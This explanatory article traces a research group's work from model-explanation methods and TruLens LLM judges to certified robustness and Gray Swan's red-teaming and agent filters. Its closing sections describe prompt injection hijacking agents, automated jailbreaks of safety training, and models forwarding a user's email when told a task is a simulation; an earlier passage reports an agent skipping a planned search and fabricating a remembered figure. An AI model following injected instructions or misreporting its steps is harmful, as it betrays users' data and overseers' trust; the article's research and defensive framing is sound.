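In May 2024, Snowflake announced an agreement to acquire TruEra's platform for testing and monitoring AI systems, and all three founders joined the company. Datta became a principal research scientist and leads AI research there. Sen is a senior engineering manager working on trustworthy AI systems, according to Snowflake's page *Shayek Sen* (Snowflake's spelling).

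In his Snowflake staff profile, *Anupam Datta*, Datta says that his earlier results, including those on Shapley values, had "a significant impact on products at TruEra and Snowflake". The TruEra manual supports this claim for TruEra, but there is less evidence for Snowflake. Snowflake's machine-learning documentation includes an "influence sensitivity" plot, the name TruEra used for its charts of how an input's influence varies with its value. The shared name suggests that the chart came to Snowflake with TruEra, but it doesn't show which algorithm computes the influences.

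Datta and Sen still argue for QII's principles. On 23 January 2025 they posted Snowflake's *Machine Learning Models Require the Right Explanation Framework*, an update of an article they had written with Divya Gopinath. They require an explanation to reflect an input's real power over the outcome, capture causal influence, answer many kinds of question, and be accurate.

Datta and Sen's main example is a US presidential election, with each state's vote as an input. California has the most electoral votes, but it votes so predictably that it seldom decides the winner, whereas Pennsylvania often can. QII also assigns California little influence on who wins, because replacing its vote with a random draw from its recent votes rarely changes the vote or the winner. But California matters a great deal if the question is why a candidate got 306 electoral votes instead of why they won. Datta and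 Sen warn that an analyst can similarly answer the wrong question about a loan model by explaining its score when the applicant wants to know about the decision.

The choice of comparison group also matters. Asking why Jane was refused when John was approved is different from asking why she was refused when other women were approved. Datta and Sen see explanations mainly as a way to test and debug models during development, a more modest aim than the 2016 one of telling people like Mr. X why a model classified them as it did.

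### TruLens changes its purpose

Members of TruEra's research team first developed the open-source library TruLens at Carnegie Mellon, according to its early website, so in this case the code itself moved from the university to the company. When TruEra (2021) released it that August, the library explained neural networks and could measure the influence of both inputs and units inside a network. The company named Leino and colleagues' 2018 paper on image classifiers as a key source. Datta, Sen, Lu, Leino, Fredrikson and Zifan Wang presented the library at a 2021 conference, in *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (2022).

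By 2023 many companies were building chatbots on large language models, often ones they could access only through another firm's servers. Companies that couldn't see inside the model had little use for gradients. TruEra repurposed TruLens to score these applications from their inputs, outputs and intermediate results. It usually did this with an LLM judge, which is a large language model instructed to score another AI system's work.

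Its best-known checks apply to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model to answer from. Suppose an employee asks whether they can carry unused holiday into next year. The application retrieves two passages from the staff handbook, one allowing employees to carry five days forward and one listing public holidays. It then answers that the employee can carry five days forward and that the company will pay for the rest.

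Context relevance compares each passage with the question. On TruLens's default scale of 0 to 3, the passage on carrying days over should get a 3 and the list of public holidays a 0 or 1. Groundedness splits the answer into separate claims and checks whether the passages support each one. The claim about five days is supported, but the promise of payment is not, because neither passage mentions it. Answer relevance compares the answer with the question and should be high, since the answer addresses what the employee asked. The low groundedness score therefore points to a fault in the language model, which invented the payment, rather than in the search.

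If the handbook were out of date, all three scores could be high and the answer still wrong. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* acknowledges that an incorrect answer can count as perfectly relevant. The judges are also instructed to give a refusal such as "I don't know" full marks for groundedness and none for answer relevance, so one has to read the scores together.

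Snowflake's tests, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, suggest that TruLens' *RAG Triad* is optimistic in saying that good scores on all three checks give confidence that an application is "free from hallucination". On 11,000 examples with human labels, about 22% of the claims the groundedness judge accepted were unsupported. Nearly half of the passages the context judge rated relevant were not. The answer judge was almost always right when it called an answer relevant, but it rejected about a third of the correct answers. Its test was also easy, because the wrong answers belonged to different questions.

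### Agent GPA: separate judges for an agent's plans and actions

An AI agent can take dozens of steps where a simple RAG application takes two, so errors can start in many more places. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide the evaluation among several LLM judges. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The judges read a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, including its plans, tool calls and results. Sen and Datta are among the paper's eight authors, seven of whom list Snowflake as an affiliation.

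Each judge's instructions have a fixed part, which defines what to look for, and a part for the particular agent, which describes how the agent works and gives one or two sample errors. The judge lists the problems it finds, cites the step where each occurred, and gives a score from 0 to 3. In one sample error, an agent had planned to search for a statistic about women in computing, but instead wrote that it remembered the figure and answered without searching. The logical consistency judge should flag that nothing in the trace supports the figure, and the plan adherence judge should flag the skipped search.

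In their main test, Jia and colleagues ran the judges on TRAIL, a benchmark by other researchers in which experts had marked the errors in agents' traces. The test used 59 traces, containing 281 marked errors, from an agent that answers research questions from the web. Annotators assigned each error to one or more judges. The framework also defines a goal fulfilment score, which measures whether the agent did what the user wanted, but the results cover only the other six scores.

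| Judge | What it checks | Errors assigned | Identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | Is the plan a good route to the goal? | 14 | 71% | 37% |
| Tool selection | Did the agent choose the right tool for each task? | 104 | 97% | 65% |
| Plan adherence | Did the agent do what it planned? | 65 | 89% | 52% |
| Tool calling | Did it use each tool correctly and read the result faithfully? | 128 | 97% | 88% |
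| Logical consistency | Does each step follow from earlier ones? | 140 | 83% | 76% |
| Execution efficiency | Did it avoid wasted steps? | 119 | 93% | 76% |

Together, the separate judges identified 267 of the 281 errors (95.0%) and cited the right step for 241 (85.8%). A single general judge, even with a description of the agent, identified 154 (54.8%) and cited the right step for 138 (49.1%). The gap was widest for minor errors, of which the separate judges found 81% and the single judge at most 30%. The separate judges found all 129 of the most serious errors.

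This is a large improvement, but some of it may come from making six attempts at each trace instead of one. Jia and colleagues did not run the general judge six times and pool its findings, which would have separated the benefit of specialized instructions from that of repetition. The result also depends on who matches the judges' findings to the marked errors. People on the project did this for the headline figures, but when an automated marker graded the tool-calling judge with the same instructions, the share of errors identified fell from 96.9% to 78.6%.

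False alarms are harder to assess than the precision column suggests. Precision is normally the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and Jia and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to real errors that TRAIL's experts had missed. The counts suggest another explanation. The plan quality judge correctly flagged 10 errors, missed 4 and wrongly flagged 17, which gives the reported accuracy of 92.5% only if the cases counted are the 281 marked errors. The same holds for the other five judges. The 17 wrong flags would then be genuine errors that annotators had assigned to other judges. In that case, the table shows how well the judges keep to their own subjects, but not how often they flag a step with nothing wrong in it, which an engineer reading the reports would most want to know.

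The test on Snowflake's own product was much smaller, with 17 traces from an agent that answers questions about company data. The traces did not show the agent's plans, so the test used only the logical consistency and efficiency judges. Their scores agreed with people's on 13 and 15 traces, respectively. Jia and colleagues report that the judges' findings led to improvements in the agent, but the traces are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

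### Whether an LLM judge measures influence

An LLM judge does not measure influence in the sense used from AdFisher to QII. It shares the earlier work's aim of finding the source of a result, but that work relied on interventions, whereas a judge only reads a record of what happened and gives an opinion about where things went wrong. Its report would not meet the standard Datta and Sen set in January 2025, that explanations must capture causal influence.

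In the holiday example, the groundedness judge can confirm that a passage contains the five-day rule, but the model might have written "five days" from memory without using the passage. Testing this would require removing or altering the passage and asking again. Likewise, an agent may abandon its plan early and then fail for an unrelated reason. A judge could correctly report the abandoned plan and still mislead an engineer about the cause of the failure. Jia and colleagues come close to conceding this when they discuss why the tool-calling judge identified 97% of its errors but cited the right step for only 41%. They suggest that finding the precise origin of such an error requires "a causal trace of the model's reasoning chain", which current models do not readily provide.

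In principle, one could intervene on an agent by restarting it from the suspect step with a corrected plan or tool result and checking whether it then succeeds. Jia and colleagues mention systems that record and replay traces as a promising direction, but they did not test their judges this way. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so each suspect step would need several replays with the correction and several without. A judge has to read the trace only once, so using one is a sensible way to choose which steps to replay.

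## From explaining models to testing their robustness

While Datta and Sen were turning influence measures into a product, Matt Fredrikson, Klas Leino and Zifan Wang were working at Carnegie Mellon on a weakness in the models themselves. An attacker can often make an image classifier misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a model robust if such changes don't affect its answers.

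Wang came to the subject through model explanation. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models* (2023), he recalls that the first lecture he attended at the university's Silicon Valley campus was Datta's, on influence-directed explanations, and that it settled his decision to do a PhD. Datta and Fredrikson became his joint advisers.

### Fragile models and fragile explanations

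In 2021 Datta, Fredrikson, Leino, Lu, Sen and Wang taught a tutorial called *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness: Connected at the Hip* at KDD, a data-mining conference. Many explanations of image classifiers rely on gradients, which measure how fast a class's score changes as each pixel changes. A tiny change to a picture that flips the prediction can also change the gradients sharply, so two pictures that look identical can get different explanations.

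Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, worked out one form of this connection. Imagine every possible picture as a point in space, with a boundary between the pictures that a model labels "cat" and those it labels "dog". The shortest route from a picture to the boundary is the smallest change that flips the answer, so a good explanation should point along it. That direction is perpendicular to the boundary, or "normal" to it in the language of geometry, hence the title. They proved that

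‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − x′‖

where g(x) is the gradient explanation of picture x, x′ is the nearest point on the boundary, n is the perpendicular direction there, and λ limits how fast explanations can change from one picture to its neighbours. At x′ the explanation is n itself. On the way back to x it can drift by at most λ for each unit of distance, so stable explanations must stay close to the right direction.

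To test this, the researchers took 1,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and compared an ordinary network with three robust ones trained on adversarial examples. Finding the exact nearest boundary is computationally infeasible, so they used the closest adversarial example that any of several search methods found. The average distance between the explanation and the boundary's direction was 8.48 for the ordinary network and 2.25, 1.61 and 0.41 for the robust ones.

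Part of this large drop may be due to shorter arrows rather than more similar directions. Two arrows of length one can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 8.48 means that the researchers did not scale the arrows to that length. Robust training tends to shrink gradients, and short arrows are close together whichever way they point. The researchers also measured the proportion of an explanation's total score that fell inside a box people had drawn around the object, which does not depend on the arrows' length. With integrated gradients, this proportion was 50% for the ordinary network and 65% for the robust one. Both measurements suggest that explanations of robust models are more trustworthy, though neither directly tests whether a tiny change scrambles an explanation.

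### A network that certifies its own answers

Training on adversarial examples protects a model against attacks that somebody has already thought of. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, wanted certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size ε alters the prediction. Their design, the GloRo Net, works like this:

1. The network gives every class a score, as usual, and the highest score wins.
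2. For each rival class i, a number Kᵢ bounds how fast the gap between the winner's score and the rival's can change per unit of change in the picture.
3. The network adds εKᵢ to each rival's score, which is the most that the rival could gain on the winner. The highest of these totals becomes the score of an extra class meaning "don't know": max(fᵢ + εKᵢ).
4. If the winner still has the highest score, the network gives its answer with a guarantee. Otherwise it abstains.

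Suppose "cat" scores 4.0, "dog" scores 2.5 and K is 2. The gap is 1.5 and can close by at most 2 per unit of change, so the network can certify its answer against every change smaller than 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If ε is 0.5, dog's total is 3.5 and the network answers "cat". If ε is 1, dog's total is 4.5 and the network abstains.

A useful K is hard to get. Leino and his co-authors calculated the most that each layer can stretch a change and multiplied the results. This overestimates K, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the bound came to more than ten million, so the network would abstain on practically everything. They then included the "don't know" class in training, which reduced the bound to 15.8. That class is never the correct label,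 so the network can only do well by widening the gaps between scores and keeping K low.

In the results below, certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network both classifies correctly and certifies. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Pictures | Size of change (ε) | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, GloRo Net | Certified accuracy, GloRo Net | Best earlier certified accuracy |
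|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

The last column covers only methods whose guarantees are certain. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of a picture, did better on CIFAR-10 at 64.2%, but its guarantees have a small chance of being wrong. It also took more than ten hours to certify the test set, while the GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds because K is the same for every picture and only has to be computed once.

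These results are good, but the guarantee is very modest. An attacker who spread a change of 0.14 evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture could change each by less than one of its 255 brightness steps. The network lost almost nine points of ordinary accuracy in exchange. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. Wang added noise to a picture of an anchor until a GloRo Net gave certified answers that a person would be unlikely to share. Wang concluded that a network must be robust to use the features people use, but that robustness is probably not enough.

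Full-size photographs needed a different architecture. Deep image networks usually consist of blocks that compute x + g(x), where g is a small network. The obvious bound on how much a block can stretch its input is one plus the bound for g, but this is accurate only if x and g(x) point in the same direction, which they seldom do. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) replaced g with a single linear step, making the whole block linear and its maximum stretch easy to compute.

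They also changed the training to push all rival classes away at once. The original method pushed away only the closest rival, which on Tiny-ImageNet changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of pictures. Certified accuracy rose to 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and 33.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, and reached 35.0% on ImageNet, where nobody had previously obtained guarantees of this kind. The size of change was still 0.14, which is a much weaker guarantee for a large photograph than for a small one, because an attacker has to spread the same total over many more pixels.

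### The group's own doubts about certification

By late 2023 the researchers were asking in print whether this was worth doing. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, who included Wang, Datta and Fredrikson, admitted that companies deploy fragile models anyway and that few use certified defences. (The ℓₚ in the title stands for a family of ways to measure the size of a change.)

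One objection is that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Mangal and colleagues themselves list visible attacks, including patterned eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a stop sign register as a speed limit. They reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, and that nobody can write down a formal definition of "looks the same to a person" for a certificate to use instead. A second model could be trained to judge similarity, but an attacker could then fool both models. This is a decent argument for studying small changes but a weaker one for deploying the certificates, because a system can meet the minimum requirement and still be fooled by a visible patch.

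They argue mathematically against the supposed trade-off with accuracy. If pictures of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a function exists that is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify. The theorem doesn't show how to train a network to find it, and Mangal and colleagues concede that the network would need extra capacity. Abstaining also has a drawback, because an attacker who can't change the network's answer may still be able to make it abstain.

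Certification does offer an end to the cycle in which each defence lasts until someone invents a better attack, because a certificate covers every change within its limit, including those that nobody has tried. *Position* (2025), a later paper, argues in its subtitle that certified robustness does not yet imply security. It concludes that the method "still has a long way to go" before wide deployment, though it could eventually help in high-stakes uses. Mangal and colleagues were more hopeful about the research, but the two papers largely agree about the state of practice.

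### From image classifiers to language models

GloRo's method does not carry over to current language models. Like BERT, these models depend on attention, and Hu and colleagues point out that standard attention has no finite K. They tried versions of attention with a finite K, but none was competitive, even on images. A guarantee about small changes also suits text poorly, because adding a sentence is not a small change in the way that dimming a pixel is.

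In 2023 Wang, Fredrikson and others found that automated attacks could defeat language models' safety training. Without robustness certificates, developers had to keep testing their models against attacks and fixing what failed, a cycle that certification was meant to end.

Wang has since worked on that kind of testing. He went from Carnegie Mellon to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, then to the data company Scale AI and later to Meta. His *Publications* list names him as adversarial robustness lead for the 2026 safety report on Muse Spark, a Meta AI model. Leino still gave Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation on both 2023 certification papers.

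The same list includes *Representation Engineering* (2023), led by Andy Zou, a co-author of the ImageNet paper. Of the later work on language models, it most resembles the 2018 work in which Leino, Sen and others measured internal influence. To study how a model represents honesty, for example, Zou and colleagues give it pairs of prompts that differ in whether they call for honest answers, and record the activity of its units. They look for a direction (a weighted combination of units) that captures the difference within the pairs. They can then measure where a new response falls along that direction, or shift the model's activity along it and see whether the answers become more or less honest.

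Internal influence starts with an output and finds the units that affect it, and researchers then work out what those units represent. In representation engineering, researchers first choose a concept, such as honesty, and measuring it shows only that some pattern of activity accompanies it. That pattern might have little effect on what the model writes, just as the most active units in the 2018 image classifier were often not the ones that mattered to its output.

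Pushing the activity is an actual intervention, and it makes a larger change than a gradient describes, so it can reveal effects that a gradient misses. But a large push may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Leino and his 2018 co-authors had restricted their measure to real inputs to avoid this.

### Gray Swan and its customers

Fredrikson now runs Gray Swan, a security company he founded with Zico Kolter, another Carnegie Mellon professor. Kolter is its chief scientist and sits on OpenAI's board. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) describes three products. Arena is a series of public contests in which people win prizes for making AI models misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. Shade is an AI system that red-teams models automatically. Cygnal is a filter that watches a deployed model or agent and blocks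 actions that break the customer's rules. Gray Swan trains Shade and Cygnal on records of attacks from Arena. Arena had more than 15,000 participants in May 2026, and Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* now gives the number as over 23,000.

Cygnal's customers write their rules in ordinary language, an approach that resembles Legalease, the policy language Sen helped design for Bing. But the Bing checker applied its rules mechanically once the data had labels, whereas Cygnal is a trained model that judges each case and offers no guarantee. In a June 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Kolter compared provable protection to bug-free software, describing it as a good goal that the field probably won't reach soon.

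Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026. Wing Venture Capital and Madrona led the round, and Snowflake's venture arm took part. Snowflake has also built Gray Swan's protection into its AI platform, so customers can block an agent's actions there as well as score its recorded steps with TruLens. Datta's employer thus both invests in and partners with his former collaborator's company. The announcement does not mention Datta, and the two firms had ordinary commercial reasons to work together.

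Gray Swan also tests new models for the labs that build them. According to Link, 11 recent system cards cite the company. System cards are the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Fredrikson said in the interview that the concern with Anthropic's Mythos was whether a coding agent running on the model would keep to its task when it fetched text containing hostile instructions.

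So Gray Swan tests its own customers. Link names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, and a company that depends on such customers has a reason to go easy on them. Fredrikson said Gray Swan still finds ways to break the models that leading labs bring to it, which suggests the tests are not a formality, though this is his own account. He came closest to addressing the conflict of interest when he said that outside institutes serve as independent judges in Arena. That is a sensible safeguard for the contests and would be worth having for the tests that labs commission too.

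### Fredrikson's views on securing AI agents

Fredrikson argued in the interview that greater capability does not by itself make a model harder to attack. He pointed to a chart comparing models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attackers had hijacked them through instructions hidden in material they were reading. He saw essentially no correlation. Kolter saw a slight correlation, but noted that more capable models also tend to get more safety training. That makes the chart hard to interpret, though it is still evidence against the idea that scale alone will solve the problem.

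Fredrikson was also surprised by a contest in which attackers could try to deceive either a person or an AI agent doing the same tasks in a web browser. Skilled attackers fooled the people 60 to 70% of the time, but fooled a couple of the agents only a handful of times. Because agents and people fail in different ways, he didn't conclude that agents are safer. Some leading models, he said, will still forward a user's email to a stranger if they are told in a message that the situation is only a simulation.

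Fredrikson advises controlling what an agent does more than what it reads. A coding agent that comes across a malicious instruction three hours into a job should not necessarily stop, but a filter should stop it if its next action would break a rule. A bank that uses agents also needs ordinary limits on which systems they can reach. Agents now usually have all the permissions of the person they work for, which Fredrikson called "a disaster".

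Common flaws in conventional code, such as a failure to check the length of an input, have well-known repairs. Fredrikson said that AI security has nothing comparable yet. He is more hopeful about the code that AI agents write. Before he worked on AI, he wrote programs whose security a computer could verify, which he estimates can take 10 or 20 times as long as writing the same program in Python. Few companies will pay for that, but an agent could do the tedious part. Because the guarantee would apply to the program itself, it would hold even if the agent's model were unreliable, provided that someone had specified the right property to prove.
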